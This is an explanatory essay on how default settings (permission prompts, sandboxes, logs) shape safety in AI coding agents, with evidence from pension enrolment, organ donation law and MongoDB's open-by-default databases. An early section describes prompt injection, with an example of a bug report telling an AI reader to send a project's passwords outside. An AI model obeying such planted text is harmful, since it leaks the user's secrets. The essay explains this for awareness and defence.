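# How default settings in AI development tools affect safety

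## What a default is, and how it influences choices

A default is the setting that applies when nobody chooses another. A new phone comes with a ringtone, a screen brightness and a rule about which apps can see its location, and an owner who never opens the settings keeps all of them. The tools that people use to build software, and that AI companies use to build their models, also have defaults. Some of these affect safety because they determine whether an AI model must ask before it deletes a file, which parts of a computer it can reach, whether anyone keeps a record of what it did, and which tests a new model goes through before release.

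A default is the option a person gets by doing nothing. If a clinic books patients into appointments for a flu shot, the default is still to go unvaccinated, because a patient who ignores the appointment letter doesn't get the shot. Similarly, if an installer recommends a protective feature but leaves the box empty, the default is "off". A rule is opt-in if people must act to be included, and opt-out if they must act to be left out. The default effect is how much making an option the default increases the share of people who end up with it.

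### Coding agents and their settings

A coding agent, for example Anthropic's Claude Code, is an AI model that edits files and runs commands on a computer to carry out a programming task. The developer types a request, such as "find out why this test fails and fix it". The model responds with an action, such as opening a file or running a command. An ordinary program carries out the action and returns the result as text, and the model then picks its next action. This repeats until the task is done. Unless something limits them, the commands run with the developer's own access to the machine, so the agent can also erase a folder or upload a file of passwords.

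It might do so by mistake or because of prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material an agent reads to divert it from its user's task. For example, a developer might ask an agent to fix a bug that a stranger reported on a public website. Below the bug description, the stranger has added an instruction for any AI that reads it to send the project's passwords to an outside address. The model receives both the developer's request and the stranger's report as text, and it can mistake the added instruction for part of its task.

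How much damage a coding agent can do depends partly on its permission mode, the setting that determines which actions it may take without asking. In a cautious mode, the agent stops before each risky action and shows a permission prompt, where the developer can approve or refuse it. The developer can also save an allow rule, which lets the agent take that kind of action without asking again. In bypass mode, the agent acts without prompts or automatic checks. In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model reviews risky actions before they run, instead of the user. Prompts only help if people read them, and people pay less attention as they answer more of them, a problem known as approval fatigue.

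Once a sandbox is on, it works without anyone monitoring it. It limits the files and network addresses a program can reach, and the operating system or a virtual machine (a simulated computer inside the real one) enforces the limits. Web browsers contain a sandbox, so a recipe page cannot normally open tax returns stored on the same laptop.

People need logs, the records a program keeps of its own activity, to work out afterwards what an agent did, though logs do not prevent anything by themselves. A browser keeps a history of visited pages unless its user opens a private window, so someone who used a private window last week cannot look up which pages they visited in it.

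The remaining kind of setting is inside a company's build pipeline, the shared code and automatic steps it uses to train, test and release a model or other software. The pipeline's checks run on everything that passes through it, whether or not the developers thought about the problem being checked for. Engineers and research teams, rather than customers, keep or change these defaults.

A poor default in any of these places can create a misconfiguration, which is a security weakness caused by how software is set up rather than by a flaw in its code. The software works as designed, but it is unsafe on every machine whose owner hasn't changed the default.

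### Endorsement, ease and endowment

People often keep settings they are free to change. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) uses three explanations from an earlier paper by Dinner and colleagues: endorsement, ease and endowment.

Endorsement means that people read the default as advice. A developer whose coding agent asks before each command by default may conclude that the company has seen what goes wrong otherwise. If the sandbox is off by default, the developer may conclude that sandboxes are for unusual cases. People give the advice less weight when they distrust its source, as Tannenbaum and colleagues found in a study that Jachimowicz and colleagues cite. A developer who thinks the prompts exist to shield the vendor from blame will probably discount them.

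Ease is the simplest of the three, because keeping a default usually takes less effort than changing it. A developer who wants to turn on a sandbox that is off by default has to learn that it exists, find the setting, perhaps install another component, and fix whatever stops working. That effort is a reason to leave it off. Permission prompts are an exception, because keeping them on takes repeated effort. A worker enrolled automatically in a pension plan has nothing further to do, but a developer who keeps the default of being asked has to answer every prompt. Adding a single allow rule stops the prompts, which gives the developer an easy way to abandon the default.

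Endowment refers to the value people put on what they already have. They judge alternatives as gains or losses from their present position, and losses weigh more. Developers deciding whether to use a sandbox have the same two options whatever the default, but if it starts on, they would give up protection by switching it off, and if it starts off, they would give up convenience by switching it on. It is hard to say how much this matters in the first minutes after installation, before the developer has got used to anything.

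### How large the effect is

Jachimowicz and colleagues combined every study they could find, up to May 2017, that compared opt-in and opt-out versions of the same choice. The analysis covered 58 datasets from 35 articles, with 73,675 participants. On average, the opt-out version increased uptake of the pre-selected option by d = 0.68, with a 95% interval from 0.53 to 0.83.

The statistic d (Cohen's d) expresses the difference between two groups in standard deviations, the usual measure of how far individuals spread around their average. If monthly savings have a standard deviation of $100, a d of 0.68 means that the opt-out group saves $68 more on average. For yes-or-no choices the authors used an arcsine conversion, which in its standard form is

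d = 2 arcsin √p(opt-out) − 2 arcsin √p(opt-in),

where each p is the share of people who end up with the option. On this scale 0.68 corresponds to a rise from 50% to about 81%, or from 10% to about 38%. Across the 38 yes-or-no data sets the average gain was 27 percentage points.

The interval of 0.53 to 0.83 describes uncertainty about the average effect. The range in which the next default's effect is likely to fall is far wider. Of the 58 results, 46 were positive and statistically significant, ten were indistinguishable from zero, and two were negative, meaning that the opt-out version lowered uptake. Chance differences between samples account for only about 2% of the variation in results.

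Some of the remaining variation was related to the type of choice, with larger effects for consumer purchases and smaller ones for environmental choices. Two trained coders also rated how strongly each study's design was likely to trigger each of the three channels. A one-point higher rating for endorsement (on a scale from 0 to 2) was associated with a d about 0.32 larger, and the presence of endowment with one about 0.31 larger, although the endowment result was not statistically significant when the errors were calculated differently. Ease made no measurable difference, but the authors caution against reading much into this because the ratings were rough and the studies seldom varied how hard it was to switch. Even with all these factors in the model, the share of variation that chance cannot explain fell only from 98% to 92%.

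Strength of preference may explain some of the remaining variation in how much defaults influence people. In *Defaults Are Not the Same by Default*, a popular account of the work in Behavioral Scientist, the researchers suggest that defaults influence people most when they care little about the choice. They use search engines as an example, since few people mind which one they use and Google has paid billions of dollars to be the default. If that is right, a developer should be more likely to keep the default for a log setting than for a setting that interrupts work twenty times an hour.

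Defaults may also have more influence when people decide quickly. *The Limits of Defaults* (White, Jiang and Albarracín, 2021) reports experiments in which participants decided whether to donate money to a good cause, some of them with only two seconds to choose. Defaults in favour of donating had an advantage when decisions were quick, and little or none when people took longer. The stakes were tiny, ten cents in the first experiment. Haste also cannot be the only explanation for default effects, because the paper's table of earlier research lists enrolment in a retirement plan as a slow decision with a clear default effect. Still, a developer clicking through an installer is closer to the two-second condition than a security team that spends a month choosing settings for a whole company.

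### The dispute over publication bias

All of these averages rest mostly on published studies, and a study that finds a striking effect is easier to publish than one that finds nothing. If enough null results go unpublished, the published average is too high. Since 2022, researchers have argued over how badly this distorts the literature on choice architecture, or "nudging", which includes defaults and other changes to how a choice is laid out that leave every option open.

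The argument began with *The effectiveness of nudging* (2021), in which Mertens, Herberz and colleagues pooled about 450 effects from more than 200 studies. The average effect was d = 0.45, later corrected to 0.43. For defaults alone they reported 0.62, close to the earlier figure. They also noticed that small studies tended to report bigger effects, a warning sign of publication bias. They calculated that severe bias would reduce the overall average almost to zero, but they thought the data only partly supported the assumption that the bias was severe.

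In *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) ran the same data through many statistical models of how publication bias might operate, and gave most weight to the models that predicted the data best. The overall average effect fell from 0.43 to 0.04. They give no separate figure for defaults, but the average for the group that contains them, interventions that change the structure of a choice, fell from 0.58 to 0.12, with an interval from 0.00 to 0.43. The evidence for and against any average effect in this group was almost evenly balanced. When they kept only the most precise estimate from each study, the group's average was 0.23, and the evidence favoured an effect by about three to one. "No evidence for nudging" is therefore a poor summary of the results for this group.

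A companion letter, *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions* (Szaszi, Higney and colleagues, 2022), also put the corrected average near zero but named defaults as an exception. It cites the 2019 meta-analysis for that exception, so it does not count as a second piece of evidence. The meta-analysis included its own check for bias, which unexpectedly suggested that eight studies with large effects were missing and that the true average was nearer 0.80. It urges caution, since such checks can mislead when results vary this much. However, *Meaningless Means #1* (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2022) points out that researchers may not bother to run or publish studies of defaults because everyone already expects defaults to work, which could explain the pattern.

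They object mainly to the averaging itself. The largest effect on food choices in the pooled data came from a cafeteria where customers ate more pasta when served bigger portions. Averaging that effect with the effect of rearranging a restaurant menu tells us nothing useful about either. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) also objects that the correction models assume true effects follow a symmetrical bell curve, so an average near zero implies that nearly as many nudges backfire as work. Yet 91% of the observed effects are positive. Either many backfires went unpublished, or the true effects are lopsided, with many small successes and a few large ones, and we can't tell which from the data alone.

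Newer work has not settled the question. *Emotion Beyond Bias* reports a 2025 synthesis of fourteen meta-analyses by Hu and colleagues, which found an average effect of 0.27 that disappears after one standard correction for small studies. The average for the group that includes defaults was 0.40 before any such correction. The review also reports that trials by two government "nudge units" produced gains of 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 in academic journals. The government trials excluded changes of default, so this comparison applies to published nudges in general and does not measure the effect of defaults.

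Defaults seem to have a real effect in many settings, but its usual size is uncertain and quite possibly well below 0.68. No one in this dispute has isolated defaults and found no effect. The evidence does not justify applying the figure of 27 percentage points to coding agents, which no study from before mid-2017 could have covered. The effect in coding agents has to be measured in the tools themselves.

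### From a setting to an outcome

Even a well-measured default effect is only part of the evidence needed to judge safety, because it shows how many people end up with a setting, not how many accidents they avoid. A default affects outcomes in four steps, any of which can fail: someone sets the default, people keep or change it, their behaviour follows, and an outcome follows.

Suppose a company decides that its coding agent should run in a sandbox by default. The new default may never take effect, because it applies only to new installations or because an employer's settings override it. Where it does take effect, developers may turn the sandbox off after the first blocked download, and those developers may be the ones doing the riskiest work. Others may keep it on but loosen its limits until the agent can access the passwords the sandbox was meant to protect.

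A default influences behaviour least when it asks for repeated effort. *Emotion Beyond Bias* separates choices that persist once made, such as registering as an organ donor, from behaviour that a person must repeat, and predicts that changing how a choice is set up will do much less for the latter. The paper does not test this prediction, but it fits the difference between a sandbox, which stays on, and a permission prompt, which works only if someone reads it carefully every time.

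A sandbox that stays on and blocks what it should may still prevent little harm if attackers have an easier way in, or if the accidents it guards against were already rare.

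## Retirement saving and organ donation: what happened when the default changed

Much of the belief in the power of defaults rests on pension enrollment lists and organ donor registers. Both changed enormously when employers and governments changed the default. Researchers have since checked how much more money people ended up with and how many more organs were available for transplant. Those effects are much smaller, and it is not certain that changing the default increased the number of organs at all.

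### Automatic enrolment in workplace pensions

The retirement studies mostly concern the 401(k), a savings account that American employers arrange for their workers. Workers choose what percentage of their pay to contribute and which fund to invest it in, and many employers add a contribution, called a match. Under opt-in, a new worker who doesn't fill in the enrolment form contributes nothing. Under automatic enrolment, the employer deducts a set percentage of pay, usually between 3% and 6%, and invests it in a set fund. Workers can change the percentage or the fund, or stop contributing.

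In 2001, Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea published the best-known study of a switch to automatic enrolment in retirement saving. They compared workers hired before a large American company began enrolling new employees automatically with workers hired afterwards. Among employees who had been at the company for 3 to 15 months, participation rose from 37% to 86%, according to *Influencing Retirement Savings Decisions with Automatic Enrollment and Related Tools* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2024), a review that Madrian co-wrote.

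Nearly two-thirds of the automatically enrolled workers were also still contributing the default percentage to the default fund at the time of the study. The same pattern is clearer at another employer, which raised its default rate from 3% to 6%. Under the 3% default, 28% of employees with 15 to 24 months' service contributed 3%, and 24% contributed 6%, the lowest rate that earned the full match. Under the 6% default, only 4% contributed 3%, while 49% contributed 6%. The right rate surely differs between a 25-year-old with student debt and a 55-year-old who owns a house, so when about half of employees contribute the same percentage, many of them probably didn't choose it.

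Procrastination seems to explain much of this. In a 2001 survey at one large employer, 68% of employees felt they were saving too little and 24% planned to save more soon, but only 3% did. Another employer had for a time set no default and required each new employee to state a contribution rate by a deadline. Three months after hiring, participation under this rule was 28 percentage points higher than under the opt-in system that replaced it. Under opt-in, participation took two and a half years to reach the same level.

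Many of the people a default enrols would therefore have enrolled anyway, only later. Data from several large employers fit this. Automatic enrolment raised participation by 50 to 67 percentage points at six months of service, but by 31 to 34 points at three years, which is still a very large effect. Participation is a poor guide to how much people save, because a default of 2% or 3% of pay brings in small sums and can lead people who would have picked a higher rate to save less.

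### From enrolment to money saved

In *Smaller than We Thought?*, Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024) tried to track savings to the point where workers leave their employer. The group, which includes three of the four people who wrote the review, started with the records of about 200 firms and found 86 cases in which a firm had introduced an automatic savings policy. Nine of these policies, introduced between 2003 and 2011, met the group's conditions, chiefly that the policy covered only new employees and that no further automatic policy followed within the five years studied.

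Four of the nine firms introduced automatic enrolment. Two already had it and added automatic increases, which raise a worker's contribution by 1% of pay each year, up to a ceiling, unless the worker opts out. Three introduced both at the same time. The researchers compared 62,430 employees hired in the year after these changes with 55,937 hired in the year before.

They could not simply compare account balances, since workers hired a year apart live through different stock markets. Instead they calculated what each worker would have accumulated at a steady return of 5% a year:

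b(t) = 1.05^(1/12) × b(t−1) + c(t) × (1 + m × v) / 12

Here b(t) is the balance after t months as a share of annual salary, c(t) is the worker's contribution rate that month, m is the employer's match rate, and v is the share of the match that the worker gets to keep on leaving. After subtracting withdrawals, they converted the final balance into the constant contribution rate c* that would have produced it over the worker's T months at the firm, with no match and no withdrawals:

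c* = 12 × b(T) × (1.05^(1/12) − 1) / (1.05^(T/12) − 1)

Suppose a worker contributes 3% of pay and the employer matches it dollar for dollar. If the worker keeps everything, c* is 6%. If the worker leaves the job before the match becomes theirs, c* is 3%, and if they then withdraw half of what remains, it is 1.5%. The worker counts as one participant in all three cases.

The table shows the estimated gain in c*, in percentage points of income, as the calculation accounts for more of what workers and employers do. The last column is the unweighted average across the nine firms.

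| What the estimate includes | Automatic enrolment only (4 firms) | Automatic increases only (2 firms) | Both together (3 firms) | All nine firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year of saving, assuming 85% accept increases | 2.20 | 1.82 | 3.50 | 2.55 |
| Actual acceptance of the first increase | 2.20 | 0.82 | 3.12 | 2.20 |
| Five years of saving | 1.84 | 0.66 | 2.41 | 1.77 |
| Employer money that leavers forfeit | 1.48 | 0.60 | 1.84 | 1.40 |
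| Withdrawals | 0.62 | 0.23 | 0.81 | 0.60 |

The drop from 2.55 to 2.20 comes from people opting out of automatic increases. The assumption that 85% accept them comes from an earlier study whose data mostly ended before the first increase was due, so it counted people who had not yet opted out. In a wider sample of 21 firms, Choi and colleagues checked whether contributions rose on the scheduled dates. On average, 43% of workers accepted the first increase, 36% the second and 29% the third. Some of the others had not refused but were already at or above the ceiling. Among workers below it, acceptance also fell, from 54% to 48% to 39%.

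Acceptance of the first increase ranged from 14% at one firm to 87% at another. At plans run by the investment company Vanguard, acceptance stayed between 60% and 63%. The researchers suspect that workers in their own sample were more aware of when each increase was due. When they substituted Vanguard's rates, the gain rose to 0.87 points for automatic increases alone and 1.11 points for both policies together, still below the early estimates.

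Over five years, workers hired under opt-in also caught up, because they joined the plan late but then raised their contributions faster. Automatic enrolment did not keep workers at the same contribution rate for long, either. At the firms that used only automatic enrolment, about half of the employees still there after five years had changed their rate at least twice after their fourth month. Automatic increases also lost most of their advantage, because contributions grew almost as fast among workers who were not subject to them.

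A default can also limit how much people save. Of the four firms that introduced automatic enrolment alone, the one with the highest default contribution rate set it at 5% of pay. At the opt-out deadline, contributions including the match were higher among automatically enrolled employees than among earlier hires, by 2.3% of pay. By the end of the first year, the gap had narrowed to 0.6% of pay, although participation was still clearly higher. The paper concludes that the default led some people to contribute less than they otherwise would have.

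Workers can also lose savings when they leave the firm, because an employer's match often "vests", meaning that it becomes the worker's property, only after a period of service. At four of the nine firms, workers kept none of the match if they left within three years, and all of it after that. Depending on the group, 43% to 90% of new hires had left within five years, many of them too early to keep the match. A worker who saves as the default was designed to encourage can still lose half of those savings by changing jobs.

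Withdrawals are the largest item, and they more than halve what remains. People who leave a job cash out 42% of their balances on average. If an account held less than $1,000, the employer could close it and, by default, send the worker a cheque unless the worker asked to move the money to another retirement account. About 95% of the money in accounts that small left the retirement system, compared with 16% or less in accounts of $20,000 or more. Automatically enrolled workers cash out at about the same rate as others with the same balance. But automatic enrolment creates many small accounts, so the groups hired under it lost about nine percentage points more of their savings at this stage.

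The smallest accounts were common at a company the researchers call Firm A, where the default contribution rate was 2% of pay. Automatic enrolment raised participation in the fourth month of service by 72 percentage points. After the researchers accounted for turnover, catch-up and withdrawals, the gain in saving was 0.17% of pay, or roughly $40 a year on the firm's typical starting salary of about $23,500.

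Nine firms out of some 200 is a small sample, and equal weighting lets a firm with fewer than 500 new hires count as much as one with more than 62,000. Weighting each firm by its number of workers gives an initial gain of about 3.1 points and a final gain of about 0.7, which is proportionally the same fall as with equal weighting. The calculation also assumes that people who leave join an employer with an identical plan and behave as they did before. This is a simplification, but larger datasets show similar withdrawals from savings. In records covering more than two million people, 40% of departing workers cashed out their whole balance.

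Automatic enrolment still increased saving at very low cost. At the four firms that introduced only automatic enrolment, the final gain equals 19% of what comparable workers saved without it. Beshears and colleagues also point out that not every withdrawal is a mistake, since someone between jobs may badly need the money. But the figure of 0.6 leaves out borrowing. When Britain introduced automatic enrolment, it randomly assigned start dates to small employers, which let researchers isolate the policy's effect. Each month of exposure added £32 to £38 to pension savings and £7 to unsecured debt, so new debt offset about a fifth of the new saving. A smaller American study found no clear rise in debt, but its margin of error was wide enough to include the British figure.

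### Consent on a register and organs in a hospital

The organ donation debate took off with *Do Defaults Save Lives?*, a 2003 paper by Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein that compared consent rates in 11 European countries. Consent averaged 98% in the seven countries with an opt-out rule (presumed consent) and about 15% in the four with an opt-in rule (often called explicit consent), according to the summary in *Opt-out defaults do not increase organ donation rates* (Dallacker, Appelius and colleagues, 2024).

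In that comparison, "consent" means signing up in an opt-in country but only not objecting in an opt-out country, so it includes people there who have never thought about the matter or heard of the register. A person who has consented in either sense becomes a donor only if they die in circumstances that leave their organs usable, the hospital recognises this in time, the family does not stop the donation, and surgeons are available to remove the organs.

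A study described below covers six countries that switched their organ donation default. Before the switch, they had 16.7 deceased donors a year per million people, and the largest gain the study estimates for any of them is about five per million. If donations rose in proportion to consent, the six countries would have had about six times as many donors, or about 100 per million.

Donation may still be somewhat higher under opt-out. Steffel, Williams and Tannenbaum (2020), in *Does changing defaults save lives?*, reviewed experiments, comparisons between countries and studies of countries over time, and concluded that consent, donation and transplantation are all higher under opt-out, but that the rule is only one of many factors. Felder and Abbasi (2025), in *Does opt-out legislation crowd out living organ donations?*, compared 26 countries from 2002 to 2022. After adjusting for health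 spending and religion, they found that opt-out countries had between nine and ten more transplants from deceased donors per million people each year.

Countries with opt-out laws also differ from opt-in countries in other ways, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of the law. In Felder and Abbasi's sample, ten of the 16 opt-out countries had Catholic majorities, compared with two of the ten opt-in countries, and Catholic countries tend to have more deceased donation whatever the law. Adjusting for religion helps, but researchers can't adjust for every difference in hospitals, training and attitudes to death. Countries that changed their law offer a better test because researchers can compare each one with its own past.

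### What happened in countries that switched

Dallacker and colleagues studied five such countries: Argentina, Chile, Sweden, Uruguay and Wales. They began with 39 opt-out countries but had to drop 34, mostly because the law had changed before reliable international records existed. For the remaining five, they modelled the yearly odds that a member of the population became a deceased donor, allowing for a steady trend, differences between countries and the pandemic years.

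Donation was already rising by about 2.7% a year as transplant services improved, so simply comparing the years before and after a new law would credit the law with growth that would have happened anyway. After adjustment for this trend, the switch to opt-out was associated with a 1.7% fall in the odds of donation, with a range from a 6.6% fall to a 3.5% rise. The data favoured a model with no policy effect by about 160 to one. Donation also did not rise faster after the switch, which counts against the idea that a new default needs time to work.

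Schulze Spuentrup (2024), in *Does implementing opt-out solve the organ shortage problem?*, used synthetic controls and reached a more favourable result, estimating that the reforms substantially raised donation rates in Argentina and Wales. A synthetic control estimates what would have happened without a reform, using a weighted mixture of unchanged countries chosen to track the country of interest before the reform. For example, if a 70 to 30 mixture of opt-in countries X and Y closely matched Welsh donation rates up to 2015, the mixture's later rates would be used to estimate what Welsh rates would have been under the old law.

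Both of those countries are also in Dallacker and colleagues' sample. The choice of countries probably explains part of the difference between the two studies' results. Schulze Spuentrup excluded Chile because its reform also gave registered donors priority for transplants, and excluded Uruguay because its earlier rules were inconsistent. Dallacker and colleagues estimated one average effect for all five countries, so a gain in two of them might not show up in the average. Schulze Spuentrup also stopped at 2019, before the pandemic, and counted only donors who had suffered brain death. Both choices are defensible, but results from two countries are weak evidence of what would happen in a third.

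Güntürkün, Studte and colleagues (2025), in *Crowding-out effects of opt-out defaults*, widened the sample, comparing six countries that switched to opt-out with 18 that kept opt-in between 2000 and 2023. On average, the switch added 1.2 deceased donors per million people a year, a rise of 7%. The uncertainty interval runs from a loss of 0.7 to a gain of 3.1, so the data are compatible with no effect and with a rise of nearly a fifth. The estimated gains of 5.2 per million in Argentina and 4.9 in Wales agree with the synthetic-control study. In England, deceased donors fell by 3.3 per million relative to the comparison countries, but England switched in May 2020, so the COVID-19 pandemic may have contributed to the fall.

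Opt-out laws have probably helped in some places and made little difference in others. These studies don't support an effect nearly as large as the gap in consent rates.

### The dispute over living donors

Güntürkün and colleagues also estimated that switching to opt-out reduced the number of living donors, who give a kidney or occasionally part of a liver, by 4.6 per million people a year, a fall of 29%. If this is right, the new default reduced a kind of donation that it did not cover. Deceased and living donors together fell by 3.4 per million, though this change was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

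The proposed explanation is that people living under opt-out assume the organ shortage is over. In a randomised experiment with 1,721 people in Austria and Germany, participants read about a country with an opt-in or opt-out rule and then rated their willingness to donate while alive. The opt-out description made them less willing to give to friends, acquaintances and strangers, but made no difference for close family. The belief that there were already enough organs explained part of the effect on giving to friends and acquaintances. This belief depended mainly on how many people the description said had registered.

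However, a change in attitude among altruistic donors alone cannot explain a 29% fall in living donation. According to the paper, altruistic donations to people outside the family made up only 10% of living kidney donations in the United Kingdom in 2019–20 and 7% in the United States in 2021. Even if all of these had stopped, living donation would have fallen by a tenth at most.

Stefan Felder of the University of Basel argues that the fall in living donors is an artefact, and the university's *Does the opt-out system lead to crowding-out of living organ donations?* summarises the objections. The result depends heavily on which countries serve as the comparison, and some of them, such as Turkey and Cyprus, have living donation rates that vary widely from year to year. The analysis also assumes that people react before a new law takes effect, so it starts the "after" period early and includes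 pandemic years in it. This matters because three of the six switches took place between May 2020 and March 2021. Without the assumption, the fall in living donors disappears and the rise in deceased donors becomes statistically significant.

Felder's own research complicates the rebuttal. He and Abbasi studied whether a larger supply of kidneys from deceased donors makes relatives less likely to donate one. To isolate the effect, they used deaths from accidents and violence, which increase the supply of organs but should not otherwise affect whether someone gives a kidney to a sibling. They estimated that each additional kidney from a deceased donor leads to about 0.36 fewer living donations. Living donation falls here because patients have a better chance of receiving an organ, which is much less worrying than a fall caused by a false belief that the shortage is over.

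Felder and Abbasi predict that a switch to opt-out would add 6.9 deceased-donor kidneys per million people but reduce living-donor kidneys by 2.5, for a net gain of 4.4. Their estimate of how many living-donor kidneys are lost for each deceased-donor kidney gained is more credible than the figure of 6.9. That figure comes from comparing countries with different laws, so it may also reflect differences in religion and hospitals. If a new law adds few deceased-donor kidneys, few living-donor kidneys will be lost and the net gain will be small.

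### Why families and hospitals can cancel the change

In most countries doctors ask the family before removing organs, whatever the law presumes. If the dead person left clear instructions, those usually guide the decision, and if not, the relatives often have a view. The default applies only when neither has expressed a wish. Suppose a hypothetical hospital sees 100 possible donors in a year, of whom 35 had made their wishes known, and the family says yes or no in 55 of the other cases. The default then applies in only ten cases. An earlier analysis that Dallacker and colleagues cite similarly concluded that, where hospitals honour family wishes, changing the default alone would raise organ recovery by between 0% and 5%.

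Opt-out can also make the family's decision harder. When someone has registered under opt-in, relatives can take that as evidence that the person wanted to donate. The consent rate of 98% under opt-out is so high because consenting requires no action, so a person's consent gives the family almost no evidence of what they wanted. The person may have wanted to donate or may never have known there was a form. Experiments show that relatives regard such a presumed wish as weaker and more ambiguous than a stated one, and uncertain families are more likely to refuse.

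In *What Does the Evaluation of the Organ Donation (Deemed Consent) Act 2019*, McLaughlin and Mays (2024) drew on hospital audit data, surveys, and interviews with staff, the public and bereaved relatives. They report that consent rates had not risen in either England or Wales. In practice, people did not treat silence as equal to a registered "yes". Officials had added the deemed-consent rule to the old opt-in system and kept adapted versions of the existing forms, and public campaigns had failed to explain the change. Staff still needed explicit consent for some organs and for uses such as research, and they often did not know what the organs would be used for when they spoke to the family.

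The Welsh part of that finding seems to conflict with the gains that two other studies report for Wales. This may be because the studies cover different years, or because the number of donors can rise without a higher consent rate if hospitals identify more potential donors. Nobody has yet shown which explanation is right, so it is unclear how much of the Welsh gain came from the default.

Hospital capacity is the other constraint. A donor's organs deteriorate quickly, so donation requires intensive care beds, staff who recognise a possible donor, someone trained to talk to the family and a surgical team. Spain has the world's highest rate of deceased donation, and researchers attribute the rise in its rate to a national network of transplant coordinators and to staff training. Spain is often used as an example of the power of defaults because it adopted opt-out in 1979, but its donation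 rate did not begin to rise until ten years later. Iceland, by contrast, moved from the lower half of the world rankings to near the top within about four years of its 2018 opt-out law. But it has fewer than 400,000 people, so a handful of donors changes its rate considerably.

Some researchers would drop the default and require people to answer. In the Max Planck Society's *Organ donation*, Ralph Hertwig, one of Dallacker's co-authors, suggests asking everyone to record a yes or no when they apply for a driving licence or identity card, so that families have an explicit statement to guide them. Requiring an answer worked well for pension enrolment, but the evidence that it works for organ donation is weaker. Felder and Abbasi cite a field experiment in which changing the registration question from an opt-in to a yes/no format did not measurably change how many people registered.

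### Recorded choices and outcomes

In both fields, the default had its largest effect on people's recorded choices, which were the easiest thing to count, and a much smaller effect on outcomes. Participation at Firm A rose by 72 percentage points, while savings rose by 0.17% of pay. Consent differs by more than 80 percentage points between opt-in and opt-out countries, but the best estimate is that switching to opt-out raises deceased donation by 7%, and the true effect may be zero. The effect on outcomes can be smaller because later events can undo or offset a choice that people make by doing nothing.

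The default's effect on retirement savings later shrinks because some workers opt out or cash out, others who were not enrolled automatically catch up, and employers take back some money under their plans' rules. With organ donation, the person who accepted the default has died, so relatives and hospital staff decide whether the donation goes ahead.

Researchers in both fields mostly recommend changes to these later steps. Choi and colleagues suggest making it harder to withdraw savings between jobs, and carrying a worker's contribution rate over to the next employer. McLaughlin and Mays want shorter forms, more staff training and greater legal weight for decisions on the donor register. These changes would do little to raise enrolment or registration, which were already high.

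## Databases, Office macros and model files: changing an unsafe software default

Several widely used programs have replaced an unsafe default with a safer one, and these changes are a closer guide to coding agents than anything in retirement saving. An unsafe software default can do harm on the day someone installs the program, while the success of a pension default or an organ donation law depends on what other people do years later. Researchers can also count the machines that an unsafe software default leaves open by trying to connect to them.

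### Databases open to anyone

MongoDB is a program that websites and apps use to store data such as customer accounts and orders. By default, early versions accepted connections from any network the computer was on and did not require a password. As KrebsOnSecurity (2017) explained, anyone who found a server with these settings could browse, copy, overwrite or delete its databases. Requiring a password or accepting connections only from the same computer would have kept most strangers out.

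In February 2012 Roman Shtylman, a MongoDB user, asked for the first of these changes in the bug report *mongodb 10gen debian package listens on all interfaces by default*. He argued that the program should expose a database only if its user asked for that. MongoDB made the change in version 2.6, a little over two years later, but kept releasing updates to the 2.4 series with the old setting until April 2015.

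Shodan is a search engine for internet-connected devices and services. In July 2015 it found nearly 30,000 MongoDB databases that anyone could open without a password, according to Shodan's *It's the Data, Stupid!*. They held 595 terabytes of data, and 40% ran version 1.8.1, which was already very old. The problem seemed likely to fade as people moved to newer versions.

By December the number had instead risen to at least 35,000. Shodan's *It's Still the Data, Stupid!* reported that the most common version among them was 3.0.7, which was released after the default changed. That version and 3.0.6 accounted for 4,266 of the open databases, about one in eight. Three releases from the 2.4 series, which had the old default, accounted for another 7,038. Old versions were therefore still a large part of the problem, but not all of it.

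### Why newer versions were open too

Shodan suggested two explanations. People might have upgraded MongoDB but kept their old settings file, or they might have deliberately loosened the new setting.

The old settings file is a plausible cause because MongoDB had put the safer default in the settings file rather than in the program itself. According to MongoDB's documentation, between versions 2.6 and 3.4 only the official packages for the main families of Linux limited the database to local connections by default. They did this with a line in the settings file, without which the program accepted connections from everywhere. Someone who upgraded from 2.4 to 3.0 and kept a settings file without that line would still have had a database open to connections from everywhere.

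People who got version 3.0 in some other form, such as a plain download, never received the safer default. Some of the open 3.0 databases may therefore have belonged to people who had not changed any settings, an explanation that Shodan did not mention.

Owners could also loosen the default deliberately. Many companies run their website on one computer and its database on another, and under the safer default the website cannot reach the database. According to a comment in the settings file, quoted on MongoDB's issue tracker, users could accept connections from every network by disabling one line. That let the website connect, but it also let in everyone else unless the owner set a password or a firewall.

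Shodan's counts show which version each server ran, but not what was in its settings file or where the owner got the program, so they are not enough to distinguish between these explanations. MongoDB's management told Softpedia in a statement that the exposure resulted from how a user might configure the database, and that MongoDB itself had no security issue. That is fair for users who removed the protective line, but not for those who installed version 2.4 and left its settings unchanged.

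MongoDB 3.6, released in late 2017, put the restriction into the program itself. An old settings file without the line no longer left the database open, and neither did an installation from a plain download. People whose website ran on another computer still had to loosen the setting. When announcing the change in an earlier test release, Spencer J warned users that they might see the error "Connection refused", and pointed them to a security checklist before showing them how to accept remote connections again. Someone pointed out on MongoDB's issue tracker that the 3.6 upgrade notes explained how to reopen the database without first telling readers to set up passwords. MongoDB later added a warning.

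By then criminals had found the open databases. In early 2017 they hijacked more than 33,000, wiping the contents and leaving ransom notes, according to SecurityWeek's *Over 1,400 MongoDB Databases Ransacked by Threat Actor*.

Far fewer databases are open now. Morag (2026), in *MongoDB Ransom Isn't Back*, used Shodan to find more than 200,000 MongoDB servers on the internet, of which 3,100 were fully open, about a tenth of the number in December 2015. The safer default probably helped, but a decade of extortion also gave owners a strong reason to protect their databases, and the two counts may define "open" slightly differently. Of the 3,100 open servers, 1,416 had a ransom note in place of their data. The attackers seem to have made very little money, since SecurityWeek reported that the Bitcoin wallet named in nearly all the notes had received only about $400.

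Morag, who works for the security company Flare, also found that the old default survives in some container images, which are ready-made bundles of a program and its settings that developers often share. A developer who uses one gets the settings its maker chose, whatever MongoDB's own default is. Over three months, Morag found 763 public images that set MongoDB to accept connections from every network without a password. These images do no harm until someone connects them to the outside world, and most had few users, but two projects had each been downloaded more than 15,000 times.

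### Twenty-five applications compared

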